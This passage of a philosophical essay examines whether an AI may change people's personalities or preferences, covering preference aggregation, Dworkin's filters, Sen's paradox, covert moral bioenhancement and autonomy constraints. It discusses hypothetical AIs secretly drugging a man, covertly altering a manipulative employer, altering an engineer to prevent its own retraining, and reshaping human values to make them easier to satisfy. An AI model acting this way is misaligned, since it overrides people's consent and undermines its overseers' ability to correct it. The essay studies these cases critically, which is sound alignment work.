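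Weak preferences can outweigh a strong one if enough people hold them. If Ben stood to lose 10,000 units, 10,001 neighbours who each gained one unit would outweigh him. If an AI had 100 million users, a gain of only 0.001 units each would add up to 100,000, so even preferences too faint for anyone to mention could outweigh his loss.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a harsher case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority dislikes even knowing that a small minority lives among them. If the majority is large and prejudiced enough, adding up satisfaction favours removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are too fantastic to test a moral theory, because real bigots don't want anything that intensely. Chang answers that their preferences needn't be so intense, because the sum will still favour removal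 if there are enough bigots or few enough victims. He adds that counting intolerant preferences could change the outcome of ordinary decisions, such as whether to restrict immigration. Ben's case is also realistic, since plenty of streets have one quiet man and many people who would mildly prefer a chattier one.

### Leaving some preferences out

An AI could ignore certain preferences before adding up the rest. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that if we look only at amounts of satisfaction, we can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism. He proposes "input filters", which exclude some kinds of preference from the count.

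Ronald Dworkin's filter, from *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), counts people's personal preferences, which are about what they themselves get or enjoy, and excludes their external preferences, which are about other people. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black people might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. If all 99 of Ben's neighbours want him to be sociable only because they think a man ought to be, the filter excludes their preferences from the sum, and the AI does not change Ben because only his −40 remains.

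Dworkin described counting external preferences as a form of double counting. Suppose two equally sick patients need the last dose of a medicine, and one has 40 devoted relatives while the other has nobody. If the relatives' wishes count, the popular patient gets the medicine, although he doesn't need it more. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the relatives is undercounting, because their wishes are as real as anyone's. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what it is supposed to prove, and notes that Dworkin later said he had meant it to summarise his argument, not to make it.

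Chang prefers to argue from utilitarianism's appeal, which is that it gives everyone's interests equal weight. A Nazi's wish for Jews to have less than others conflicts with that idea. Dworkin thought a utilitarian would contradict himself by counting the wish. Chang disagrees, because you can count a preference while believing that the theory behind it is false. But a utilitarian who did this would become a kind of political pollster, making some people worse off to satisfy theories he considers mistaken.

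This argument fits Ben's neighbours less well than it fits Nazis, because the neighbours may regard him as their equal and still find quiet people dull. A better reason to ignore their wish is another principle Chang relies on, that each person should decide what to value in his own life.

The economist John Harsanyi at first proposed a narrower filter that removed only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our obligations to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This filter would hardly help Ben, because his mother loves him and most of the neighbours mean well. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's suggestion that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences.

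Chang wants to exclude external preferences entirely, because giving them less weight would not always protect Ben. If the AI counts them at a tenth of their strength, the 99 neighbours contribute 9.9 units and the AI leaves Ben unchanged. With 401 neighbours, they would contribute 40.1 units and the AI would change him.

### Kind wishes

Excluding these preferences entirely means that Ben's mother's hope that he will be happy counts for nothing, just like the spite of someone who hates him. This seems unfair to her. A defender of the filter can reply that the sum already includes Ben's happiness as his own, and that he shouldn't get a larger share of anything because his mother loves him. That is a good answer when the AI has to choose between Ben and somebody with no family, but it is less satisfying when nobody else is competing with him. The filter also ignores the grief his mother would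 feel if he fell ill.

Dworkin's filter went further and excluded even preferences about a person's own life if they depended on moral or political views. Chang's example is environmentalists who get satisfaction from recycling because they believe in it. If their satisfaction doesn't count, a planner has a reason to make them recycle less. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two critics of such filters, give the example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but performs because she enjoys pleasing an audience. Dworkin's theory seems to imply that she should stay at home.

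Chang's solution is to count preferences about one's own life, whatever their source, and to leave out moral, political or altruistic preferences about how other people should live. The AI can then count the mother's wish to spend her Saturdays cooking for Ben and find recipes for her, but her wish that he become the sort of man who goes to parties gives it no reason to change him.

### What the filters let through

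Some people, such as Ben's sister and the neighbours who want help with the street party, would benefit if he were outgoing. Their preferences are personal, so the filter keeps them. If 29 of the 99 people have such reasons, the sum is 29 − 40 = −11, and the AI leaves Ben as he is. If 41 do, the sum is +1, and the AI makes him outgoing.

The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* mentions critics who doubt that personal and external preferences can be clearly separated. Chang gives one reason for doubt. If the "goods" people want for themselves include the pleasure of having their external preferences satisfied, every external preference is also personal. A neighbour could say that Ben's silence makes the street feel unfriendly to her. Once people learned which reasons the AI counts, many would start giving those.

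Dworkin faced a similar problem with voting, since a ballot doesn't record the voter's reasons. He suggested giving people rights that hold against the majority in areas such as sexual relations, where external preferences are likely to decide the vote. An AI's designers could do the same by putting people's traits off limits, instead of trying to sort everyone's motives.

A filter also doesn't settle which of Ben's preferences to use. Suppose all 99 wishes are external, but the change would make Ben value his new personality at +10.

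| How the AI counts | Neighbours | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences, with Ben's from before the change | +99 | −40 | +59 |
| Personal preferences only, with Ben's from before the change | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Personal preferences only, with Ben's from after the change | 0 | +10 | +10 |

In the last row, the AI changes Ben even though nobody else's opinion counts. Using his earlier preferences would prevent this, but the AI could still change him without asking whenever it predicted that he would be better off according to those preferences. The decision stays with Ben only if the AI must also get his agreement.

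### Sen's paradox

It may not be safe for an AI to do whatever everyone prefers, even when "everyone" includes the person it would change. Economists' weak Pareto principle holds that if every person prefers one outcome to another, the first outcome is better. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even this principle can conflict with letting people decide about their own lives.

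Amartya Sen's example concerns a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would rather the prude had to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

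We can then reason as follows:

1. Whether the lewd man reads a book is his own business, and he wants to. So it is better that he reads it than that nobody does.
2. Whether the prude reads a book is his own business, and he doesn't want to. So it is better that nobody reads it than that the prude does.
3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. So, by the Pareto principle, it is better that the prude reads it.

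These judgments go round in a circle. Whichever outcome we choose, another is better.

The same thing can happen with traits. Suppose there is one dose of a drug that makes people permanently more sociable. Ben thinks it undignified to become sociable by taking a drug. He doesn't want the dose, but he would rather take it himself than see his neighbour Rita take it. Rita would love to take it, but she would like it even more if Ben did. Each has a right to decide about their own temperament, so it is better that Rita takes the dose than that nobody does, and better that nobody takes it than that Ben does. But both prefer Ben taking it to Rita taking it.

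Sen concluded that we should sometimes refuse to do what everyone prefers, if their reasons are meddlesome. Robert Nozick thought that people should exercise their rights first, and that society should then choose only among the remaining outcomes. Allan Gibbard suggested instead that people should be able to trade their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promised not to. Chang defends this solution, arguing that a rule against such bargains between two adults would be paternalistic.

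Sen objected that Gibbard always sacrifices personal rights to the Pareto principle when the two conflict. Chang replies that the prude cares more about the lewd man's reading than about his own, and that the prude is entitled to rank his own concerns. Sen also thought the two men might refuse to trade because they believe in minding their own business. Chang says that in that case they don't both prefer the trade once we count everything they care about.

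If trading is the solution, the AI can't justify dosing Ben on the grounds that he and Rita would both prefer it to Rita taking the dose. That preference gives them a reason to make a bargain, but they haven't made one. Unlike a bargain over books, a bargain over traits can also change what the people making it want. Ben would take the drug in return for Rita's promise not to take it. Once he is outgoing, he may no longer disapprove of people like Rita, and her promise would then be worthless to him.

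The 99 neighbours could also try to trade with Ben. If satisfaction were transferable, as money roughly is, each could give up half a unit. Ben would receive 49.5 for a loss of 40, and everybody would be better off. If the neighbours wouldn't pay that much, perhaps they never cared as much as the AI assumed, though each might just be hoping that the others would pay. If Ben refused, he might value his reserve at more than 49.5, or be unwilling to sell it at any price. Some people would accept such offers because they were poor, which is a good reason to be wary of a market in temperaments, but a trade would at least require the AI to ask the person first.

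### A wish that someone were different and a claim to protection

Ben's neighbours would like his company, but he doesn't owe it to them. Colin, who lives on the same street, has beaten up two people. His neighbours also wish he were different, but they have a claim to protection because he has violated their rights and may do so again. Even Mill's harm principle would let society restrain him. Their claim doesn't depend on how many of them there are, so a single person in danger from Colin has it and 99 people who find Ben dull do not.

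Colin's neighbours are entitled to demand that he stop hitting people. If he still feels like hitting them but always walks away, they can demand nothing more. The police and courts can usually protect them without altering his character, so changing him against his will could be justified only if the danger were serious and likely, milder measures were inadequate, and the treatment would work. The treatment should also go no further than removing the danger, so an AI that reduced Colin's aggression should not also make him fond of street parties.

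Ten years in prison might also change Colin for the worse, and a pill might be kinder. That is a good reason to offer him the pill, although he would be under considerable pressure to take it if refusing meant prison.

### Efforts to change sexual orientation

Majorities often present a wish about what other people should be like as a need for protection. In the 1950s, the United States government dismissed gay employees partly on the grounds that foreign agents could blackmail them. Blackmail would have worked mainly because so many people, including the government, disapproved of homosexuality, so a change in that attitude would have removed the danger.

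For much of the twentieth century, doctors tried to make gay people heterosexual. Some gave patients electric shocks, or drugs that caused nausea, while showing them pictures of people of their own sex. Others used hormones or psychoanalysis. In 1952, a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency with another man, and he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison. Many other patients asked for treatment, often because they feared losing their families or jobs.

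The treatments don't seem to have worked. In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research and concluded that efforts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer had published a more favourable study in 2003, based on interviews with 200 people who said they had changed. He apologised for it in 2012, because he had no way of knowing whether their accounts were true. People who have spent years trying to become heterosexual, while their families and churches hoped they would, have strong reasons to report success.

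An AI might one day have a method that worked, so the case against these efforts can't rest only on their failure. If such a method had existed in 1955, an AI that added up everybody's preferences could easily have approved it, because many people disapproved of homosexuality and few were gay. It might decide differently now, since support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27% of Americans in 1996 to 70% in 2021. But it is hard to believe that changing gay people against their will was acceptable in 1955 and became wrong as public opinion changed. Chang similarly argues that the wrongness of persecution can't depend on whether the majority can change its mind. A successful programme might also have kept public opinion from changing, because fewer people would have had the gay friends and relatives who led many to reconsider.

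Dworkin's filter deals well with the majority's moral disapproval of homosexuality, which he used as an example of an external preference. It doesn't settle what to do about the patients who asked to change. They had a preference about their own lives, even if they had absorbed it from people who despised them, and Chang's version of the filter would count it. We therefore need to ask whether their consent was valid. A man who will lose his family if he refuses is in a poor position to give valid consent. Doctors who considered homosexuality an illness could also say that any patient who saw his condition clearly would want a cure, but they would be assuming that it was an illness.

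### Compulsory moral enhancement

The case for protection is stronger when the trait is a willingness to hurt people. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning drugs or other biological treatments that improve people's moral dispositions and motives. They reasoned that technology, including future ways of making people cleverer, makes it easier for one malicious person to cause what they call *ultimate harm*. *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?* (Austin-Eames, 2023) gives the example of someone who engineers and spreads a disease that kills millions.

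Most people who took part in a compulsory programme would never have hurt anyone on that scale. Suppose one person in 10 million would cause such a disaster if they could. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800 people, and the programme would change 10 million people for each of them. If the treatment worked on 90% of those who received it, 80 dangerous people would remain. Controlling access to dangerous germs would also be imperfect, but it would restrict all 800 without changing anyone's character. Persson and Savulescu can reply that such controls may fail and, rightly, that the stakes are enormous, but their argument also requires a treatment that works.

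At present there is no safe and effective drug for moral enhancement, though the hormone oxytocin is among the best-known candidates. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who had inhaled it entrusted more money to strangers, but a larger replication by Carolyn Declerck and colleagues in 2020 found no such overall effect. The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, defends compulsory enhancement in some circumstances but accepts that oxytocin isn't safe and effective for widespread use. He also cites Molly Crockett and Harris Wiseman among critics who doubt that moral enhancement is feasible, because moral judgment and behaviour are so complicated. Even if a drug did increase trust in strangers, that wouldn't always be a moral improvement, because some strangers are dishonest.

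Baccarini and Malatesti (2017), in *The Moral Bioenhancement of Psychopaths*, make a narrower proposal. They would require treatment only for psychopaths, whose typical traits include habitual lying, manipulativeness and little concern for others. They want a justification that a psychopath would have to accept if he reasoned correctly from what he already believes and wants:

1. A psychopath's own projects depend on other people being cooperative. His lies work only because most people tell the truth, and he resents unfair treatment himself.
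2. So he has reason to want other psychopaths with whom he must deal to receive treatment, even if they refuse it.
3. Anyone who applies a rule to others must apply it to himself, unless he can point to a relevant difference.
4. So he has reason to accept compulsory treatment for himself.

A psychopath could object to the third step. He may want everyone else to be honest so that he can take advantage of them, and it isn't clear that he is reasoning badly if he makes an exception of himself. If the argument worked on its own, it would also show that Ben has to become outgoing, which he doesn't. He too benefits from sociable people, since his two friends usually telephone first, and he might not want to live among people who are all as reserved as he is. The relevant difference is that Ben wrongs nobody, so the argument seems to depend mostly on the claim to protection.

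That claim applies to dangerous people, and a diagnosis doesn't reliably identify them. Baccarini and Malatesti acknowledge disputes over how to define and diagnose psychopathy and over whether safe, reliable treatments exist. If one person in 100 is a psychopath, and a test is right 90% of the time for both psychopaths and everyone else, then 11 of every 12 people it identifies as psychopaths will not be. BioEdge's *Should psychopaths be morally bioenhanced?* criticizes the proposal for not explaining how to measure success or what to do with people who refuse. It suggests a comparison with laws in some countries that require chemical castration for certain sex offenders, though those laws apply only after someone has committed an offence.

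### Doing it in secret

Some people will avoid a compulsory public programme. If 3% of everyone avoided treatment, 24 of the 800 dangerous people would remain untreated. But people who are planning a massacre have more reason than most to avoid it, and if half of them succeeded, 400 would remain untreated. Crutchfield therefore argued in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019) that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be secret. He treats moral enhancement as a matter of public health, and thinks a secret programme does better on utility, liberty, equality and fairness, while a public one does better on transparency and social trust.

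Austin-Eames replies that we need to know how far secrecy would reduce the risk. He imagines a government that disguises Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Only about 3% of people in the United Kingdom refused the Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021, so the deception would have achieved little and could have been disastrous for public trust if discovered. This demand for evidence is fair. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a few unvaccinated people make little difference to an epidemic, while even a few people without moral enhancement could each cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

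Another critic, Alexander Zambrano, would allow governments to restrict liberty for the sake of public health only if the harm is specific and imminent and they know how it would come about. Crutchfield answers that these conditions would rule out tobacco taxes and fluoride in drinking water. They seem too strict. But a tobacco tax leaves smokers with their own views about smoking, and they can vote against the tax. Secret moral enhancement would change people's values without giving them a chance to oppose it. Austin-Eames likewise argues that people can dissent from a programme only if they know about it.

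Crutchfield also claims that secrecy does less damage to autonomy, because people who don't know about the treatment are more likely to accept their new moral attitudes as their own. Zambrano objected that, by this standard, an evil genius who secretly made people worse would leave their authenticity intact. Crutchfield accepts this, arguing that all our mental states have outside causes, as when a display of watermelons at the front of a shop makes you want one. But a shopper, unlike the evil genius's victims, can see the watermelons and walk past. If authenticity only requires people to feel that their values are their own, then the better an AI hides what it has done to Ben, the more authentic he will be.

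Crutchfield also argues that people who object to a public programme would suffer from knowing that it was going ahead anyway, and that secrecy would spare them this. Austin-Eames points out that others might be pleased to know that everyone was becoming kinder, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. Crutchfield's argument would also give the AI a reason never to tell Ben about the drug in his tea, since he would be upset to learn about it.

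## Autonomy as a constraint or as a goal in an AI's decisions

Designers who agree that an AI should respect Ben's authority over himself must still write that respect into the rule it uses to choose actions. For each action *a* open to the AI, let B(a) be the total benefit to everyone, n(a) the number of people the AI itself modifies without valid consent, and N(a) the number whom anyone, including the AI, modifies without valid consent. The AI can only estimate these quantities, so it uses their expected values, written E[ ], which are averages weighted by probability.

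| Autonomy as | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| A quantity to maximise | Choose the action with the highest −E[N(a)], which means the fewest expected violations |
| A finite penalty | Choose the action with the highest E[B(a)] − λE[n(a)], where λ is the price of one violation |
| A side constraint | Remove every action for which n(a) might be above 0, then choose the one with the highest E[B(a)] |

If the only benefit of making Ben more outgoing is a net gain of 59 units to his 99 neighbours, the AI leaves him alone under all three rules, provided λ is at least 59. The rules lead to different decisions when changing one person would protect others, when the benefits are enormous, and when the AI is unsure whether someone's consent is valid.

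### Changing one person to protect five

Marcus owns a small company. Five of his employees want to leave, and he plans to have an AI secretly remove that wish over the next few months. Ben's AI finds out. If it does nothing, five people will be secretly altered. If it secretly alters Marcus so that he no longer cares about controlling people, only one person will be. An AI that treats autonomy as a quantity to maximise would alter Marcus.

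Warning the employees would score even better if it were certain to stop Marcus, since N would be 0. If a warning has a 75% chance of stopping him, the expected number of violations is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so altering him still scores better. This AI prefers the warning only if its chance of working is above 80%.

Suppose Ben also works for Marcus, and the AI predicts that an outgoing Ben would chat to everyone in the office, hear about the plan and expose it. Secretly making Ben outgoing would also bring N down to 1, and the rule doesn't distinguish between him and Marcus, even though some people will feel that Marcus deserves to be changed.

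Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, holds that a moral theory contains a constraint against a type of act only if it forbids one such act even when that act would prevent several others of the same type. Nozick had described theories that fail this test as a "utilitarianism of rights". They would let an official punish someone he knows to be innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several people.

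Nozick held that rights limit what anyone may do, even to reduce rights violations. He admitted that this can look irrational, because if violations are so bad, it seems we should want as few as possible. His answer was that people lead separate lives. Ben might accept a painful operation because it would benefit his own health later. But if the AI changes him to protect five employees, he bears the loss and they benefit, and the six of them do not form a larger person whose gains could make up for that loss.

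The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that valuing autonomy doesn't require a constraint. He thinks valuing autonomy means deferring to people's own priorities, even imprudent ones, and, much as Chang does, leaving out external preferences. An AI with these values would ignore the neighbours' wish for Ben to be different, but it would still change Ben to protect the employees, because five people would keep the lives they want and only one would lose his.

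Chappell makes the same point about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. He argues that the five also have views about what happens to their bodies, which people forget when they say that respect for autonomy means deferring to the man about his. Chappell accepts that killing differs from letting die, but thinks this difference has nothing to do with how much someone values autonomy.

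This argument is convincing if autonomy is a good that people can have more or less of, but less convincing if autonomy is sovereignty. The employees have authority over their own minds but not over Ben's, so deferring to them about their own minds doesn't give the AI permission to change him. Chappell could reply that this builds the difference between doing and allowing into the idea of authority. It does, and people who take sovereignty as basic will accept that. Chappell also supports strong rights against interference with people's bodies, because he thinks things go better when people have these rights. Designers who care only about results could want a constraint on an AI for similar reasons.

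### Putting a price on violations

Under the penalty rule, a large enough benefit always outweighs the penalty for a violation. If λ is 1,000, the neighbours' 59 units of benefit are too few to justify changing Ben. But faint preferences among 100 million users could add up to 100,000 units, and the AI would then change him despite the penalty. Raising λ to a million would protect him only until the AI found, or mistakenly thought it had found, a benefit of more than a million units.

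Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, notes a similar weakness in moral theories whose constraints give way when the stakes are high enough. An agent that could turn whole galaxies into whatever it values will soon face stakes that high.

A penalty deals neatly with uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, recommends multiplying the weight given to breaking a rule by the probability that the act breaks it. With λ at 1,000, a 1% chance that Ben's consent is invalid counts as 10 units against the change, and the AI goes ahead if the change is worth more than that. Huemer points out that a finite weight can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. That may be enough for people, who seldom face such circumstances, but a powerful AI could face them more often, or believe that it did.

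Designers also have to decide whose violations to penalise. If the penalty covers everyone's, the AI again has a reason to change Ben to protect the five employees. If it covers all the violations the AI itself will ever commit, the AI might secretly alter an engineer to stop the engineer from retraining it to manipulate five people. A side constraint forbids this because it applies to what the AI is about to do now.

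### Preserving people's options

An AI could also try to protect what people are able to do. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) define agency as having valuable goals available in the future and being able to achieve them. They worry that, for an AI that serves people's intentions, simplifying those intentions will be easier than fulfilling them.

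In one of their simulations, a person repeatedly chooses among four actions whose long-run values start equal and drift at random. An AI adviser slightly raises the value of whichever action it recommends, with 1/200 of the force of the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person increasingly chooses a single action. The model assumes that advice changes values, so it isn't evidence of how strong that effect is in real life, but it does show that a weak push can matter if repeated.

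Mitelut and colleagues therefore propose adding a separate term for agency to whatever else the AI maximises. Roughly, the AI would choose the action with the highest value of

(expected human approval) + Σ Uᵢ × fᵢ

where fᵢ is how much goal *i* will be worth to a person after the action, taking into account whether he can achieve it. Uᵢ is 1 if that value has stayed the same or risen. If it has fallen, Uᵢ is a penalty factor, ζ, which designers can set so that no gain makes up for a loss. The sum covers everybody's goals.

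Suppose that quiet evenings are worth 8 to Ben, his two old friends 6 and parties 2, for a total of 16. The AI could raise parties to 12, but this would lower quiet evenings to 3. The plain total would rise to 21. If ζ is −10, the evenings contribute −10 × 3 = −30 and the total is −12, so the AI leaves him alone. But if the AI makes quiet evenings worthless to Ben, they contribute −10 × 0 = 0 and the total is 18, which is more than 16. Apart from any difference in approval, the AI would therefore make the evenings worthless rather than leave Ben unchanged. Applying the penalty to the size of the fall in value would fix this.

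A corrected formula would still measure what Ben can do, not whether anyone asked him. An online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* mentions related work by Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021), in which an "altruistic" agent helps a "leader" by giving the leader more options, even if it doesn't know the leader's goals. Such *empowerment objectives* are attractive because the AI needs no theory of what is good for Ben. It can clear the snow from his path and let him choose whether to go out. But being more at ease with strangers would also give Ben more options. If the drug in his tea would raise the number of things he can comfortably do on a Saturday from 10 to 30, the AI has a reason to give it to him secretly. And since the agency term adds up everyone's goals, it could also favour changing Ben to protect the five employees.

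One reader of the summary objected, much as Demski's reader had, that an AI that learned human values would protect people's options anyway. The reply was that agency probably needs protection outside ordinary optimisation, because human values are flexible and biology sets no firm limit on how far a system could deplete them. This supports a constraint at least as well as it supports another term in the sum the AI maximises. As a practical measure, Mitelut and colleagues suggest something close to a constraint, in which the AI would check its proposals against basic rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because calculating the effect of each action on everyone's future would be hopeless.

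### The safety case for an absolute constraint

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives reasons for absolute constraints that apply even if rights aren't absolute. One is that an AI that wants to do something terrible is probably flawed. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI would correctly conclude that it should secretly change a million people, and a 1 in 100 chance that a flaw would make it wrongly want to do so. If it does want to, the odds are 100 to 1 that it is flawed, so when a prohibition stops it, the prohibition will nearly always prevent a mistake.

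Designers could try to get the same result by making the AI believe that secret changes never help anyone. Barrington warns against feeding false beliefs to a capable learner. The learner may discover that the belief is false or, if it can't give the belief up, draw other false conclusions from it. An AI convinced that secretly lifting someone's mood can't help him might conclude that antidepressants don't work. With a constraint against secret changes, the AI can believe that the drug would make Ben happier and still not put it in his tea.

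Constraints also make it safer for a system to learn by trial and error after its release. Forbidding it to try covert steering does little harm, because covert steering would hardly ever be the right choice.

All this assumes that the constraint matches what its designers intend. Barrington gives the example of an AI that is forbidden to kill people but makes them so miserable that they kill themselves. Similarly, an AI forbidden to steer Ben could coach his mother to steer him.

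### A thousand small risks

Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI for the sociability drug. It checks their consent carefully, but each person's consent still has an independent 1% chance of being invalid, perhaps because the person is hiding pressure from his family. If the AI gives all of them the drug, it should expect 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 violations. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%.

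If the constraint forbids any act that might violate it, the AI must turn away all 1,000 people, including about 990 who gave valid consent. It could hardly talk to anyone either, because even a chat about films might lastingly change someone in a way they hadn't agreed to. If the constraint forbids only acts that are certain to violate it, it will almost never apply.

The natural compromise is to let the AI act only if the chance of a violation is below a threshold, such as 5%. Under this rule, it may give the drug to each of the 1,000 people, although it is almost certain to wrong some of them.

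In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) pressed this objection with the example of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop him only by shooting him. The theory they consider permits this if he is setting off the avalanche on purpose and forbids it if he isn't. With a threshold, you may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is small enough. But if there are two such skiers, the chance that each is innocent could be just below the threshold while the chance that at least one is innocent is above it. The theory then seems to permit shooting either skier, but not both.

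The AI could apply its threshold to all its actions combined. After five people, the chance that it has committed at least one violation is 4.9%, and a sixth would bring it to 5.9%. So it must refuse the sixth because of the people who came before him, even though his consent is just as good as theirs. Huemer notes that, on such a view, the proof needed to convict a defendant could depend on how many trials the jurors had already sat through. A developer could also avoid the limit by running 200 copies of the AI and assigning five people to each.

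The threshold could instead apply to each person separately. The AI may then help all 1,000, since nobody faces more than a 1% risk. This fits the idea that when a right is violated, a particular person has a complaint. Huemer objects with the example of a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways, each of which saves far more lives than it takes. If the threshold is 10%, the soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But he may have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%. By the same reasoning, an AI could pick one of 100 towns at random and put the sociability drug in its water.

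Barrington proposes that the AI round the expected number of violations for each act to the nearest multiple of some unit, and reject acts with a higher rounded number than the alternatives. It then chooses the remaining act with the greatest expected benefit. If the unit is 1, a 1% chance of wronging one person rounds to 0, so the AI may go ahead. A 1% chance of wronging each of a million people comes to 10,000 expected violations, so the AI must not. This is better than ignoring every risk of 1%, which would treat the two cases alike. But if 1,000 people each face a 1% risk, an AI that considers them as a single plan gets 10 and must drop it, while one that considers them one at a time gets 0 every time and may go ahead. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the AI has already taken some risks, but then the sixth person may again lose out because of the risks the AI took with the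 first five.

### Where to put the threshold

Any threshold can also seem arbitrary. Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable and a 28% chance forbidden. He tries to derive a threshold from the principle that one should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Choosing the dominated option seems irrational, so the principle is hard to reject.

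To apply this to Ben, we can represent an absolute duty by infinite values. Let p be the chance that his consent is invalid.

| | Consent invalid (p) | Consent valid (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Ben as he is | The AI keeps its duty: +∞ | 0 |
| Change Ben | The AI breaks its duty: −∞ | +20 |

Leaving Ben as he is gives a value of at least 20 with probability p, while changing him does so with probability 1 − p. Leaving him alone is at least as likely to reach every other level of value. It therefore dominates if p is at least 0.5, so the AI must not change him.

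This gives Tarsney's threshold a justification, but 50% is alarmingly high for brain implants. Dominance doesn't forbid the AI from going ahead when there is a 49% chance that Ben's consent is invalid. Designers can reasonably choose a much lower threshold, but they would need reasons other than dominance, such as how hard the change is to undo.

Risk thresholds can also give an agent a reason to stay ignorant. In an example of Barrington's, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, with a bullet in one of its 100 chambers. If that chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. If a 1% risk of killing is acceptable, Ronnie should pull the trigger. But if he knew the bullet was next, he would have to refrain, and if he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to pull. He can therefore save the others only if he doesn't check whether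 the bullet is next.

An AI that wants to help all 1,000 people would similarly have a reason not to look for pressure from their families. If it investigates and finds the 10 invalid consents, it may help only 990. Barrington's rule weakens this incentive because violations usually count as bad outcomes too, but an explicit duty to investigate would be safer.

The strict part of the constraint might best depend on something the AI can check. Designers could forbid the AI to modify anyone who hasn't agreed through a set procedure, such as an interview with an independent person, or anyone whose agreement it has specific reason to doubt. This would rule out drugging the randomly chosen town, where nobody has agreed, but allow the AI to help the 1,000 people who asked. The AI would still change about 10 of them without valid consent. The developer would have to accept this in advance, and would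 owe those people an apology and help afterwards.

### Boundaries and the duty to protect others

Carlsmith contrasts two ways of caring about what other people want. One is to act on a "universal compromise will" that combines everyone's preferences. The other is to give weight to people's preferences while respecting boundaries around what is theirs, such as their bodies and homes. He imagines kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and stack boxes of them in their gardens. An AI acting on the combined will would have to weigh the neighbours' dislike of the paperclips against the owners' enjoyment. An AI that respects boundaries would leave the owners alone. It would also leave Ben's reserve alone, but could still count everyone's preferences about when to hold the street party.

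Carlsmith doesn't claim that we have a settled account of where these boundaries lie. He thinks a violation inside a boundary often justifies crossing it, as when parents abuse a child at home. But if a peaceful civilisation spent all its resources on paperclips, we should probably leave it mostly alone. On this view, Marcus's plan for his employees might justify interference, but Ben's quietness doesn't.

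A constraint on the AI's own acts doesn't tell it to do anything about Marcus. Barrington's Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, and an AI could likewise take great care over Ben's consent while ignoring the five employees. To give it a reason to help, designers could put a goal inside the constraint. Let m(a) be the number of people whom others modify without valid consent, and μ the weight the AI gives to preventing each case. The AI would then maximise

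E[B(a)] − μE[m(a)], choosing only among actions the constraint allows.

This AI warns the employees and doesn't alter Marcus or Ben, even though the warning has only a 75% chance of working. In effect, it accepts an expected 1.25 violations by Marcus to avoid committing one itself.

A sensible constraint would cover helping someone else change a person as well as changing the person directly. If Marcus asked the AI to write the messages that would change his employees, it would have to refuse, because writing them would make it part of the change. It would also have to refuse if Ben's sister asked for a script that would gradually make him more sociable.

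The duty to protect people also needs limits. Relatives try to change each other all the time, and an AI that tried to prevent every case would have a reason to read everybody's messages. Doing so would give it much of the unchecked power that Pettit objected to. A narrower duty could cover only serious cases that the AI comes across in its ordinary work, and require open measures such as warning the people at risk.

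The constraint is hardest to defend when secretly altering Marcus is the only way to stop him from changing a million people. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold when keeping them would lead to catastrophe. Barrington's safety argument still applies, because an AI that concludes it must secretly alter someone is more likely to be malfunctioning than right. The AI can also usually alert people who could arrest Marcus without altering his character. But if the AI is right and nobody can act in time, a million people will lose their say over their own minds because it kept to its constraint.

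## Objectives for an AI that can change the preferences it serves

Under a side constraint, the AI still maximises the total benefit, B(a), among the permitted actions. If benefit means getting people what they want, someone has to decide which wants count, because the AI can change them. We met this difficulty with the ten wishes, and again when we scored Ben's two lives out of ten. The quiet life scored 8 by his desires before the change and 2 by his desires after it, while the outgoing life went from 3 to 9.

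An AI whose goal is to serve whatever people value can meet that goal by changing their values to ones that are easier to serve. A familiar argument suggests that a capable AI would protect its goal from change, just as a pacifist would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he objects to killing now and can foresee the result. This gives us no protection here, because the AI can change people's values without changing its own goal.

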